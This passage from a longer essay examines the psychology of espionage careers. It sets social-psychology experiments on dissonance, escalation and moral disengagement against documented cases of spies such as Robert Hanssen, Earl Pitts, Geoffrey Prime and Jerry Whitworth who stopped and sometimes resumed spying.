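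Festinger and Carlsmith tested the theory in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Male students at Stanford spent an hour on tedious tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The researchers then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, the students rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not lied, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

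According to the theory, students paid $20 could tell themselves that they had lied for the money. Those paid $1 had no such excuse, so they came to believe the lie. If the same is true of spies, James Fondren, who earned little from his papers, would have had more need to believe in what he was doing than Aldrich Ames, who grew rich.

Later researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest test of this kind, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university. (Researchers have since tried similar essay tasks on AI language models.)

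Experimenters told some students to go ahead and reminded others that they were free to refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Everyone then rated the unpopular policy from 1 to 9, with 9 meaning the most support.

| What the students wrote | Reminded that they could refuse | Average support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the unpopular policy | Yes | 2.60 |
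| Arguments for the unpopular policy | No | 2.66 |
| Suggestions about other policies | Yes | 2.14 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference, although most researchers understood the theory to predict one. Writing the arguments made a difference of about half a point, but the students who wrote them still strongly opposed the policy.

Discomfort may not have caused even this small change. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, but among those who had freely chosen to argue for it, the most uncomfortable tended to support it least. They may have opposed it most strongly to begin with. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students could instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

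Some critics objected that the students who weren't reminded they could refuse still felt fairly free to do so, rating their freedom at 4.44 out of 9 on average, so the comparison may have been too weak. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in such groups, and the researchers still claimed support for the theory. They accept that their result does not disprove cognitive dissonance. But they list 103 earlier experiments of this type, only three of which averaged more than 50 people per group. Experiments with such small groups as the rest can easily produce large effects by chance.

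If freedom of choice mattered, volunteers should justify their spying to themselves more than recruits do, because nobody pushed them into it. The new results do not support that idea. They fit better with the simpler idea that a spy who keeps rehearsing reasons for what he does comes to find them a little more convincing.

### Putting more into a bad decision

People sometimes respond to a failing decision by investing more in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should receive extra research money, and others were told that a previous officer had chosen. The students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

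Students who had made the first choice themselves and learned that it had failed gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other three groups each averaged less than $10 million. Staw concluded that people put in more money to show they had been right all along.

Later research has mostly found that responsibility for the first decision makes people more likely to persist. Sleesman and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), which combined the results of many studies. But the effect may not last. In McCain's *Continuing Investment under Conditions of Failure* (1986), participants eventually cut back after repeated bad news.

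A spy who began spying to rescue his finances or his pride could easily react like Staw's students. Admitting that espionage was a mistake would mean admitting another failure, while one more delivery might still make the spying worthwhile. This fits Charney's description of a man who cannot bear to have failed twice.

However, Staw's students could abandon the failing division without losing anything. A spy who quits loses his income and still risks prison, so he might carry on because it is the sensible choice, not because he needs to prove himself right. An outside observer would find it hard to tell which reason kept him spying.

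### Lies that grow

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people get used to small wrongs and then commit larger ones. In one experiment, participants solved problems over three rounds and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. For one group, the pay per problem rose from 25 cents to $1 and then $2.50. Another group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per problem in the last. About 60% of the first group cheated in the final round, compared with about 30% of the second.

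Garrett and colleagues looked for a possible cause in the brain. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), 80 adults advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some rounds they could earn more by misleading the partner, and they exaggerated more as the rounds went on. When lying helped only the partner, the lies did not grow.

The researchers scanned the brains of 25 of these people. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less and less to self-serving lies. The more its response dropped from one lie to the next, the bigger the next lie tended to be. This would fit the idea that people lose the bad feeling that normally holds them back. But the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, and the researchers did not test whether altering its activity changed the lies.

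*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants played a game where they could bribe an official to gain an unfair advantage. People were more likely to commit serious corruption when they could do it straight away than when they had first committed a minor form of it, which is the opposite of a slippery slope. One possible reason is that a person has to excuse a single large act only once.

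Some known spies began with smaller breaches, while others moved quickly to serious betrayal. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon analyst, supplied unclassified documents before he supplied classified ones. William Kampiles smuggled a satellite manual out of the CIA partly to get his supervisor into trouble when someone noticed it was gone. He sold it only later. Pollard disclosed classified information to a South African officer without permission before he worked for Israel. Ames, however, betrayed the CIA's most important Soviet sources within weeks of his first sale.

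Even when an insider's offenses grew gradually, the small ones may not have led to the large ones. Someone who ignores security rules whenever they are inconvenient may commit minor breaches first only because he has more chances to commit them.

Getting used to lying could remove a reason to stop without making a spy want to continue, and it would not explain why Robert Hanssen called espionage an "addiction". The finding that only selfish lies grew is also hard to square with how long spies lasted. Spies who believed they were serving a cause should have had more trouble getting used to the work, yet they tended to last longer than those who spied for money.

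### Excuses that quiet the conscience

"Moral disengagement" is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. He described eight ways they do this. The table matches seven of them with spies' remarks that Wilder and the Slammer interviewers recorded.

| Way of excusing the act | Example |
|---|---|
| Claiming a good purpose | Pollard said his spying had strengthened American security interests in the Middle East |
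| Using a milder name | Jim Nicholson called his money from Russia a "pension" |
| Comparing it with something worse | Frank Terpil, a former CIA employee who sold arms and worked for Cuban intelligence, compared himself with workers at a company that sold napalm |
| Shifting responsibility | Ames said he would have acted differently had he known what the KGB would do to the sources he named |
| Spreading responsibility | Slammer spies thought they were only doing what others often did |
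| Playing down the harm | Hanssen said a little espionage "doesn't amount to a hill of beans" in history |
| Blaming the injured party | Carney thought that his Air Force supervisors had wronged him |

The missing one is thinking of the victims as less than human. Spies may seldom need to do that, because they rarely see the people they harm.

According to Charney and Irvin, spies who acted out of anger at their own agency often still thought of themselves as patriots and said they had never meant to damage their country.

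Most of these remarks date from after the spies' arrests, when an excuse could also win sympathy or a shorter sentence. They do not show that the spies used the same excuses while they were still spying, as Bandura's theory requires, or that those excuses kept them spying.

Experiments partly support this. In *Disinhibition of Aggression through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims* (1975), Bandura, Underwood and Fromson told students to punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which were not real. Students chose stronger shocks when they thought several people shared responsibility for the level, and also when they had overheard someone describe the victims as animals.

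*The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) reports a survey of staff at prisons in three southern American states. Members of the teams that carried out executions used moral disengagement more than guards who took no part. Staff who comforted the families of the victims and the condemned used it least. The executioners may have developed these views through their work, or people who already held them may have been more willing to join the teams. Their work was also legal, and they shared it with colleagues, whereas most spies have to make up their excuses alone.

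### Guilt and making amends

Wrongdoing can also make people behave better. In *Some Effects of Guilt on Compliance* (1969), Carlsmith and Gross had some participants punish another person's mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks, and others with only a buzzer. The supposed victim then asked for help with a campaign to save California's redwood trees. About 75% of those who had given shocks agreed, compared with 25% of the others.

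In *Conscience Accounting* (2014), Gneezy, Imas and Madarász found something similar with lies. People who had deceived someone for money were more likely to give to charity than those who had told the truth. Those who had lied were also more likely to give if the chance came soon after the lie rather than later, which suggests that their guilt faded.

This evidence counts against the idea that one wrong always makes the next one easier. If spies react the same way, they would be most likely to confess soon after the first delivery, before the guilt wears off. Charney also expects remorse at roughly that point.

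But a spy who feels guilty can make amends without stopping. He might give money to charity or work harder at his official job, then feel good enough about himself to keep spying. The Slammer spies believed that espionage did not cancel out their work for the government, which would make this easier.

Guilt can even help a handler. *Compliance without Pressure: The Effect of Guilt* (Freedman, Wallington and Bless, 1967) reports another experiment, in which students who had just lied to a researcher were more willing than others to volunteer for a later study. People who feel guilty seem more likely to agree to what the next person asks of them, and for a spy that person may be his handler.

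### From small lies to treason

The people in most of these experiments risked almost nothing. A lie about a jar of pennies might cost a partner a few pounds, while the names Ames sold led to people's deaths. Such serious harm could make self-deception harder, because the facts are so difficult to explain away, or it could make self-deception more necessary. Experiments with small sums of money cannot show which effect is stronger.

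The experiments also measure how fairly ordinary people behave on average, whereas spies are very rare even among people with access to secrets. A process that affects most students a little might have no effect on someone like John Walker, who by Wilder's account had little conscience to quiet, and a much larger effect on an anxious, guilt-prone spy.

The experiments support the claim that a first act sometimes changes what a person does next, even without a handler's threats or any fear of prison. They are weaker evidence of how much this matters over a career, because most lasted for hours or days.

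A modest effect could matter if it recurred every year. If a spy has a 70% chance of continuing each year, his career will last about 3.3 years on average (1 divided by 0.3). If getting used to the work raises that chance to 80%, the average rises to five years. If guilt lowers it to 60%, the average falls to 2.5 years. These figures are invented, and fear, income and his handler would also affect a real spy.

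## Robert Hanssen's breaks from spying, 1979 to 2001

Robert Hanssen stopped spying twice, once for more than four years and once for more than seven, and went back both times, so his circumstances can be compared at each start, stop and return. Two official inquiries interviewed him after his arrest. William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, led the first, the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, which published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fuller account of Hanssen's motives. It is the public summary of a secret 674-page report.

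Hanssen had agreed to cooperate in a plea bargain that spared him the death penalty, but he was a poor witness. According to Crime Library, officials interviewed him for 200 hours, and he kept saying he had a bad memory. A government assessment called that an excuse for holding back. The letters he wrote to the Russians while he was spying are a partial check on what he said later.

| Period | Service | Money he is known to have collected | Money troubles at the time |
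|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 to spring 1981 | GRU (Soviet military intelligence) | At least $21,000 | A growing family in New York on an FBI salary |
| October 1985 to December 1991 | KGB | At least $500,000 in cash, plus three diamonds | By his wife's account, near bankruptcy in the years before, from giving away his GRU money |
| July 1999 to February 2001 | The KGB's Russian successor | $50,000 | Credit card debts, car and bank loans, college fees and a mortgage he had refinanced twice |

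Hanssen's two breaks from spying add up to about 12 of the 21 years. He made one failed attempt to resume spying during the second break, in July 1993.

### The first period and the break of 1981

Hanssen joined a Soviet counterintelligence squad in the FBI's New York office in March 1979. That November, while on duty, he took a package to a GRU officer at a Soviet trade organization. In a letter complaining that the first payment was too small, he revealed that he worked for the FBI but did not give his name. He later told the Webster Commission that he had wanted "to get a little money and to get out of it."

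Hanssen's most serious betrayal in this period was telling the GRU that one of its own officers, whom the Americans called Top Hat, was working for the United States. Money had little to do with it. He said he feared that Top Hat might be a threat to him, presumably because a GRU officer could hear about a new source inside the FBI. Top Hat was General Dmitri Polyakov, who had spied for the Americans since the early 1960s. The Soviets later executed him, after Aldrich Ames had also named him.

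The two inquiries disagree about why Hanssen stopped. According to the inspector general, Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, found him in the basement in the spring of 1981 reading a message from the GRU. He played down what he had done. He said that within days he confessed to a priest from Opus Dei, a conservative Catholic organization, and broke off contact with the GRU. The commission says that he cut off contact when the FBI transferred him to Washington in 1981, and that he told his wife, his priest and a lawyer.

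Hanssen stopped spying because somebody caught him, if the inspector general is right, or because a change of job gave him a chance to stop, if the commission is right. Going home may have given Roy Rhodes the same chance.

The dates don't show whether Hanssen stopped spying as soon as his wife, Bonnie, confronted him. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* places him at headquarters in Washington from January 12, 1981. But Bonnie said the confrontation happened in Scarsdale, New York, in about 1980, according to the Deseret News' *Spy's wife says he hid activities from her*. She may have had the year wrong, or the family may have stayed in Scarsdale for a few months after he changed jobs. If she found him in 1980, he kept spying for some time after she confronted him.

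The inspector general's version probably deserves more weight. His office had Bonnie take a lie-detector test in May 2002, after the commission had reported. Her lawyer and a government official both said she passed, though such tests are not very reliable.

Hanssen told investigators that the priest had absolved him and said he need not turn himself in. According to the Deseret News' *Hanssen confessed in 1980, wife says*, Bonnie recalled that the priest first urged him to surrender and then changed his mind. Hanssen was to give his Soviet money to charity and promise not to spy again. He told Bonnie that he had received about $30,000, more than either inquiry reports, and had already spent much of it. She insisted that he give away the full amount.

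Hanssen said he sent the money in installments to a charity connected with Mother Teresa. His wife Bonnie's lawyer put the total at only $10,000 to $20,000, and the FBI could not verify any of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy's Wife Apologizes, Finds His Life Sentence 'Appropriate'*.

This arrangement resembled the amnesty Charney proposes, except that the FBI knew nothing about it, so Hanssen kept his access to secrets and nobody could warn Polyakov. Only Bonnie checked on him, repeatedly asking whether he was making the payments and whether he had gone back to the Russians.

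Even so, he seems to have kept his promise for more than four years. If he had kept it for good, he would probably never have been identified as a spy, because federal authorities knew nothing about his first period of spying until he told them after his arrest.

### The return in 1985

Around 1985 Hanssen told Bonnie that he had paid the whole debt. That September the FBI sent him back to New York, and she insisted on a cheaper house than the one in Scarsdale so that he would not be tempted again. About a week into the new job, he mailed a letter offering the KGB a box of secret documents for $100,000. The KGB paid him $50,000.

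Hanssen had more to sell than in 1979 because he had spent the previous two years in the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit, where he learned about the bureau's most sensitive sources. He said he chose the KGB over the GRU because it was more professional, took a longer view and paid better. He didn't mention that he had spied before.

In the same letter, Hanssen named three KGB officers who had worked for the Americans. He presented this as a warning about risks to his own security, since any of them might have learned of a new volunteer and reported him. It was the second time that fear of exposure had led him to betray people who might have exposed him. Ames had already named all three that June, though Hanssen could not have known that. The Soviets executed two and imprisoned the third.

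The inspector general concluded that Hanssen resumed spying for many of the same reasons he had started: an obsession with espionage, low self-esteem, a desire for recognition and a belief that the FBI would not catch him. The report adds two reasons specific to his return, that he knew he had escaped detection once and that he could now demand a large payment. It also states that having "done it before made it easier for him to do it again".

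The affidavit records two long silences even in Hanssen's busiest period, from November 1985 to June 1986 and from August 1986 to August 1987, both while he worked in New York. After the first, he told the KGB that he had been checking for danger. He had noticed that the FBI had asked a Soviet defector about Victor Cherkashin, the officer he had addressed his offer to. Including these gaps, he was silent for nearly 14 of the 21 years.

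Hanssen's handlers did not press him when he went quiet, which made it easy for him to come back. In May 1990 he told them that a promotion would keep him traveling for a year. They congratulated him, told him to "take Your time" and promised to keep watching for his signal however long he stayed away.

### The break of December 1991

On December 16, 1991, Hanssen left a package for the KGB, collected $12,000 and broke off contact. He told the inspector general's staff that he had stopped because of growing guilt, after confessing to priests. The staff were skeptical. The Soviet Union was falling apart, which made it more likely that someone with access to KGB files would talk. The FBI and CIA had also started a new joint hunt for a mole, and Hanssen knew about it. FBI officials also thought the hunt was the obvious reason he stopped, according to Time's *The FBI Spy*.

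The package Hanssen left that day supports their doubts, because he was evidently planning to continue. On the disk, he told the KGB about another promotion and proposed setting up an office in town with a special computer so that they could communicate directly. Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president nine days later.

Hanssen had lived with guilt before, though it could have overtaken him in those few days. Alen Salerian, a psychiatrist whom the defense hired and later dismissed, said that Hanssen kept confessing to Opus Dei priests through the 1980s and 1990s, according to CBS News' *Hanssen's Early Start*. If so, he confessed while spying for years, so another confession hardly explains why he stopped in that particular month. Confession may even have eased his conscience enough for him to keep spying.

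By quitting, he also gave up less money than he would have a year earlier. According to the affidavit, the KGB left him $115,000 in three packages in 1990 but only $76,000 in six packages in 1991. He had called one $40,000 payment too generous, which may be why the KGB paid him less. Neither inquiry mentions the lower pay as a reason for the break.

In November 2000 Hanssen assured the Russians of his loyalty and said he had gone quiet only "in times of extreme uncertainty", which was not the explanation he gave investigators. Each explanation suited its audience, since the Russians would value caution and investigators might think better of a spy who felt guilty. The December 1991 disk is better evidence than either, because he wrote it before he had a break to explain.

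### A failed approach and six more years of silence

In July 1993 Hanssen walked up to a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building near Washington. He said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia", and held out a package describing double agents the FBI was running against the GRU. The officer refused it and reported him. The Russian government, apparently suspecting an American trick, formally protested, and the FBI opened an investigation that never identified Hanssen. He followed its progress on the FBI's own computers.

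Hanssen said he approached the GRU because he wanted to know why it was still using double agents he had already exposed to the KGB, and because he "felt pity" for it. He denied needing money, but the inspector general found that he was looking for money from many sources at the time, and that he asked his mother for $10,000 on the day of the approach. His father had died the day before. Hanssen claimed not to remember that his father's death and the approach were so close together.

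Money alone is a poor explanation for Hanssen's approach in the garage. He already had a way to contact the successor to the KGB, which had paid him more than half a million dollars. Instead he showed his face to a stranger from another service, one he had not dealt with for 12 years. He may have feared that someone had betrayed the old channel. The inspector general stresses how reckless and self-destructive the approach was, and Hanssen said its failure had "shocked" him out of his state of mind.

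He then stayed away from spying for another six years, although he had reasons to be bitter. The FBI had suspended him for five days after a physical altercation with a female employee. In April 1994 it removed him as chief of his unit, which ended his hopes of promotion. Charney, who interviewed Hanssen in jail, traces espionage to a sense of personal failure, but Hanssen did not return to spying right after this failure.

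His mother gave him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s. In 1997 she told him that she was running out of money.

Hanssen also kept worrying about his old crimes. The affidavit lists 12 days between July 1997 and April 1999 on which he searched the FBI's case files for terms such as his own name, his address or "dead drop". He may have been preparing to return to spying, or just checking whether he was safe.

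### The return of 1999 and the arrest

In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage case on the same computer system. The FBI was looking for the spy who was in fact Hanssen, but it was investigating a CIA officer by mistake. Hanssen said he decided to "save" the officer by warning the Russians, and that the case gave him the excitement he craved.

The rescue is hard to believe in. The CIA officer had never worked for the Russians, so they could do little to help him, and the FBI's mistake was protecting Hanssen. If he wanted to clear the man, contacting Moscow was an odd way to do it. (The FBI later exonerated the officer.)

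His other explanation was debt, and the investigators agreed. He earned nearly the top FBI salary but spent more than he made. He told the Webster Commission that he was losing money every month, and adopted an interviewer's phrase, an "atmosphere of desperation". He set a goal of $100,000, which he thought would keep him solvent until he retired.

Hanssen wrote to the Russians in July and received $50,000 in August, according to the inspector general, though the commission dates both events to October. The Russians then failed to collect several packages he left for them. In March 2000 he wrote that he hated silence and begged them to "at least say goodbye". That November he finally delivered what he called the largest package he had ever produced, at least 500 pages.

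Hanssen said he later came to believe that someone had hidden a tracking device in his car. On February 18, 2001, he went to a dead drop anyway. He left a letter with his last package, telling the Russians that it was time to "seclude myself from active service". He asked them for a way to get back in touch, and said he would otherwise contact them the following year. He was about to start a third break, and he had again sensed more danger and planned a way to return. The FBI arrested him after he left the package.

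### What brought him back

The Russians could not have forced Hanssen to return. He refused to meet them, and in 1988 he told the KGB that he was much safer if it knew little about him. They still did not know who he was in 1999. He made contact first every time. They did have some power over him, since he had warned in 1985 that his documents, taken together, pointed to him. But they wrote to him with patience and praise, and he was able to ignore their letters for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Hanssen Pleads Guilty to Spying* quotes his lawyer, Plato Cacheris, as saying that he had spied "intermittently, at his option".

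The FBI eventually identified Hanssen despite his anonymity. Its evidence included his fingerprints on a garbage bag he had used to wrap a package for the KGB, and a recording of a phone call he had made to a KGB officer in August 1986. The FBI could have identified him from the recording even if he had never resumed spying after 1991.

Of Hanssen's returns to spying, the one in 1999 best fits a financial motive. His mother's gifts had replaced some of his income from spying, and he went back two years after she told him they were ending. Money also fits his return in 1985 fairly well, if his wife, Bonnie, was right that repaying the GRU money had nearly bankrupted them. But he gave up the KGB's money in 1991, and when he tried to resume spying in 1993, he did not approach the service that had paid him best.

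Bonnie's lawyer said greed could not have been the motive, because the family drove old cars and never went out to dinner. But Hanssen bought a stripper a Mercedes and jewels, and took her to Hong Kong on an FBI trip. He also spent money on school fees and an addition to his house.

Hanssen's friend Paul Moore thought he started spying for money and continued out of pride in beating a system he knew from the inside, according to CBS News' *Report Criticizes FBI Security*. Pride and excitement would explain the tone of his letters and his recklessness in 1993. Hanssen said he was addicted to espionage, but he went without it for most of two decades.

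The inspector general emphasizes the FBI's weak security. In 25 years the bureau never gave Hanssen a lie-detector test or asked him for a detailed financial statement, and it reinvestigated his background only once, in 1996. He put KGB cash into an account in his own name, at a bank a block from headquarters. He said that if he had thought the risk of detection very great, he "would never have done it".

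Weak security helps explain why Hanssen was able to spy, but it lasted throughout his career, including the breaks, so it explains the timing less well. His own sense of danger better fits when he stopped. His wife, Bonnie, found him out before or around the time of the first break, a mole hunt had begun before the second, and he suspected a tracking device before the one he was planning in 2001. His returns fit this explanation less consistently. In 1999, according to Time, he contacted the Russians again only after his searches turned up no sign that the FBI suspected him, but in 1993 he took the greatest risk of his career while a mole hunt was under way.

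### Whether the first period led to the others

The inspector general's remark that having spied before made it easier to spy again is a claim of state dependence, meaning that the first act itself raised the chance of the next. The public summary contains no separate evidence for this claim, although the secret report may. According to the summary, the flaws and background Hanssen brought to the FBI probably mattered more in his decision to spy than anything that happened to him there. That favors fixed propensity, the view that the first act only revealed an existing tendency to spy.

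A good deal of evidence suggests that Hanssen was drawn to espionage before he began spying. As a boy he loved James Bond, and he later owned a Walther pistol, a Leica camera, a shortwave radio and a Swiss bank account. Before he joined the counterintelligence squad, he spent hours in the New York office reading files on Soviet espionage that he had no reason to see.

In March 2000 Hanssen told the Russians that he had decided to become a spy at 14, after reading a book by Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow. That cannot be right, because Philby's memoir came out in 1968, when Hanssen was 24. He may have invented a lifelong devotion to please the Russians.

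Hanssen may have had a steady inclination to spy, acting on it when he had something to sell and stopping when he felt in danger. That could have produced much the same pattern even if the first period of spying hadn't changed him. This explanation also fits the far greater harm he did after 1985, because his years in the Soviet Analytical Unit had given him more valuable secrets.

The time he took to start each period also fits poorly with the inspector general's claim. He began spying about eight months after joining the counterintelligence squad. During the first break he had broad access to secrets from the beginning, yet he waited more than four years to resume. During the second he waited about a year and a half before the failed approach and more than seven years before he resumed spying. If the first act had made the next one much easier, the later waits should have been shorter.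 But Bonnie's questions and the mole hunts may have delayed him, and three starts by one man are very little evidence.

The better case for state dependence is that Hanssen's earlier spying gave him knowledge and contacts he could use when he resumed. By 1985 he knew he could sell secrets and escape notice, which he could only have guessed in 1979. In 1999 he could write to people who already trusted him, and he proposed a dead drop he had used before.

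Hanssen's earlier spying also created situations that gave him new reasons to act. He said that he approached the GRU in 1993 because it was still using double agents he had exposed, and that he contacted the Russians in 1999 because he had discovered a hunt for a mole, who turned out to be him. The investigators had reason to doubt the first explanation. But the mole hunt was real, and by their account his discovery of it was one of the two things that led him to resume spying.

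## Other spies who tried to stop

Hanssen could resume spying after each break because he knew how to reach the Russians and still had secrets to offer them. Earl Pitts, the FBI agent whom Charney interviewed first, lost touch with them in 1992, as he was moving to a job with less access to secrets.

### Earl Pitts and the missed meeting

In July 1987 Pitts was working in New York on an FBI squad that investigated Soviet officials. He wrote to a man at the Soviet mission to the United Nations whom the squad had mistaken for a KGB officer. The man showed the letter to the mission's security officer and later introduced Pitts to an actual KGB officer, Aleksandr Karpov, in the New York Public Library. In an FBI affidavit, *United States v. Earl Edwin Pitts*, Lambert (1996) traces about $124,000 in unexplained deposits over the next five years. Pitts said the KGB had also set aside more than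 $100,000 for him.

After the FBI moved him to Washington in 1989, Pitts had to fly to New York to meet his handlers. Lambert counts nine short trips between February 1990 and October 1992. On one of them, probably the last, Pitts went to the wrong place and missed his contact, and he had no telephone number or address for the man. In October 1992 the FBI transferred him to its legal division. He later wrote that his collecting "ceased when I missed your friend in New York".

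So Pitts stopped by accident, but he doesn't seem to have tried very hard to start again. In 1987 a letter to the mission had been enough to make contact, and Lambert reports no second letter. When someone asked Pitts three years after he stopped how much money the KGB was holding for him, he said he had tried to put such things out of his head.

The Russians don't seem to have looked for Pitts either. Irvin writes that a foreign service is unlikely to let a valuable spy go and may threaten him or his family if he has second thoughts. But Pitts's handlers apparently lost track of him, less than a year after the Soviet Union broke up.

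The FBI ended Pitts's break from spying. Acting on a tip from a former Soviet intelligence official, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Agent Arrested in Sting as Spy for Moscow*, it began a false-flag operation in August 1995 in which its own people posed as Russian officers. They first mailed a letter to Pitts's home, but he did not answer. Then the man he had written to in 1987, who was now helping the FBI, came to his door and said he had a guest from Moscow in the car.

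Pitts met the guest an hour later at a Civil War battlefield. He explained that he had brought nothing because "I wasn't expecting you", and that he no longer had good access. But he also said, "I'll help you if I can," and took $15,000.

Over the next 16 months he accepted $65,000. He handed over a secret FBI manual and a list of Russian officials, and suggested a lonely retired colleague whom the Russians might approach. He also planned to smuggle a Russian technician into the FBI Academy, where he gave security briefings. He found a surveillance device in November 1995 but resumed deliveries within weeks.

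While Pitts was meeting the guest, his wife, Mary, searched his home office and found the letter. Three days later she took a copy to a local FBI agent. Pitts told the agent a false story about an old informant who wanted legal advice, and nine days after that he made his first delivery to the supposed Russians. Robert Hanssen seems to have stopped for four years after his wife confronted him, but Pitts carried on even after his wife went to the FBI.

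### What the false-flag operation showed

Pitts was willing to spy again when an old acquaintance turned up with money. But he ignored the letter and had no documents ready, which suggests he hadn't been planning to.

The visit may also have frightened him. The man at the door knew what Pitts had done in 1987, so turning him away could have seemed dangerous. Mary told her sister that Pitts left the house in a "panic". But fear explains the first meeting better than the next 16 months. A man who was only afraid would have given as little as he could, whereas Pitts proposed new targets and asked for a "steady stream of payments", since small regular sums were easier to hide.

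Known cases probably make such operations look more successful than they are. If a dormant spy sends the visitor away, the FBI may have no evidence to charge him and no reason to announce that it tried. The bureau sent a similar visitor to the CIA officer it wrongly suspected of Hanssen's crimes, and he reported the approach. That is easier for an innocent man, because a former spy who reports a Russian at his door has to explain why the Russian picked him.

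### Geoffrey Prime leaves with 500 photographs

Geoffrey Prime offered his services to Soviet intelligence in January 1968, while he was a Royal Air Force linguist in West Berlin. He kept spying through nine years at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications. The KGB had offered him a pension and the rank of colonel if he defected. According to a press chronology, *The Treason of Geoffrey Prime*, he decided to defect in September 1977 but changed his mind and resigned instead. Another newspaper report, *35 Years for Master Spy*, describes him as tired of his life of deception. After resigning, he became a taxi driver.

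But when Prime gave up his access to new secrets, he took 500 photographs of top-secret documents with him. He may have kept them in case he changed his mind again, or because he didn't know how to get rid of them safely.

He did not deliver any of it for more than two years. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, described what happened next in a November 1982 statement to the House of Commons, *Security (Geoffrey Prime)*. Prime went to Vienna in May 1980 with photographic material and notes from his last period at GCHQ. In November 1981 the Russians summoned him to East Berlin, questioned him closely and urged him to find another government job. He never did, and he did not use the spying equipment they gave him.

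The KGB tried to persuade Prime not to quit, with only partial success. He met its officers when they asked but refused to return to GCHQ. Thatcher's account rests on Prime's confession, so he may have played down how much he helped the KGB after 1977.

Police discovered his spying after charging him in April 1982 with sexual offenses against young girls. While he was in custody, his wife told them that she thought he had been a spy, and they found espionage equipment in the house. The court gave him 35 years for spying and three for the sexual offenses. A member of Parliament asked whether anyone would have detected Prime if he had not committed the sexual offenses, and Thatcher accepted that nobody would have.

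### Jerry Whitworth's letters to the FBI

Jerry Whitworth, the Navy radioman whom John Walker recruited in 1974, also left his job with documents he could sell. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that he carried a foot-high stack of them off his last ship, the aircraft carrier *Enterprise*, before he retired in October 1983. He had been nervous since 1980, when naval investigators came to his base about an unrelated rape case.

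He had also been trying to get more money from the KGB. USNI News reports that he spoiled a batch of photographs so that the Soviets would have to pay for them twice. The plan seems to have failed. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Whitworth* (1988) records that he delivered photographs of messages from the *Enterprise* in June 1983 and received nothing. Walker's Soviet contact complained that the photographs were out of focus. Whitworth photographed the messages again and gave the new pictures to Walker in April 1984, but the Soviets told Walker not to pay him. Whitworth was shocked, because he had not been paid for a whole year's messages.

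Three weeks later, the FBI office in San Francisco received a letter signed "RUS". The writer said he had passed on top-secret code material for several years. He offered to help break up a spy ring in exchange for immunity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects Use of Letters in Spy Trial* (1985).

Whitworth's lawyer eventually admitted that his client had written the letters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Admitted Spying in Letters to FBI, His Lawyer Says*, the lawyer said Whitworth had felt remorse ever since he realized that the secrets were going to the Soviet Union and not to an ally. The timing suggests that the unpaid money mattered too.

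The FBI replied through personal advertisements in a newspaper. *Spy Ring* (Blum, 1986) quotes one that proposed a meeting in Mexico and offered to pay for the trip. Whitworth wrote back that he had "great difficulty in coming forth", particularly because the chance of anyone learning of his past was "extremely remote, as long as I remain silent". In August 1984 he gave up the idea of coming forward, saying he had been naive to think he could stay anonymous.

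ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022) reports that the FBI and the Justice Department declined to give Whitworth immunity. USNI News reports that the attempt failed because he could not bring himself to follow through. Both may be right, since he would have had to give the FBI his name before he could be sure of a deal.

These letters are unusually good evidence about why spies don't confess, because Whitworth wrote them before anyone suspected him. He weighed a risky confession against what he thought was a tiny chance of exposure, and chose silence. He badly underestimated that chance, as Walker's ex-wife called the FBI about three months later. He had also asked for much the same terms Charney wants to offer. If an office had existed to guarantee those terms, it might have broken up Walker's ring a year earlier, though Whitworth would still have had to believe the guarantee.

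He did tell Walker that he wanted to stop. *Walkers Spy Case Defies Parallels* (McKelway, 1985) quotes a letter in which he thanked Walker for his help and admitted that the decision "doesn't fit in with your advice and counseling over the years". Time describes him as miserable and unemployed, keeping house in a trailer on a Navy pension of $1,200 a month while his wife studied for a doctorate. Spying had brought him $332,000, or about $3,000 a month over nine years.

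Walker seems not to have threatened Whitworth. He expected him to come back for the money. In a letter meant for the KGB, Walker predicted that Whitworth would fail as a stockbroker, would not adjust to living off his wife's income and would "attempt to renew cooperation within two years". The Los Angeles Times' *Californian Seized as 4th Spy Suspect* (1985) quotes the letter, which the FBI had seized.

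Nobody can know whether Walker was right, because the FBI arrested him in May 1985 and Whitworth gave himself up two weeks later. When FBI agents first knocked on his door, Whitworth was at his computer writing Walker a friendly letter about buying a house. He had stopped spying about 13 months earlier but had not broken with Walker, who had recruited him. The judge sentenced Whitworth to 365 years in prison.

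### Robert Lipka and Theodore Hall

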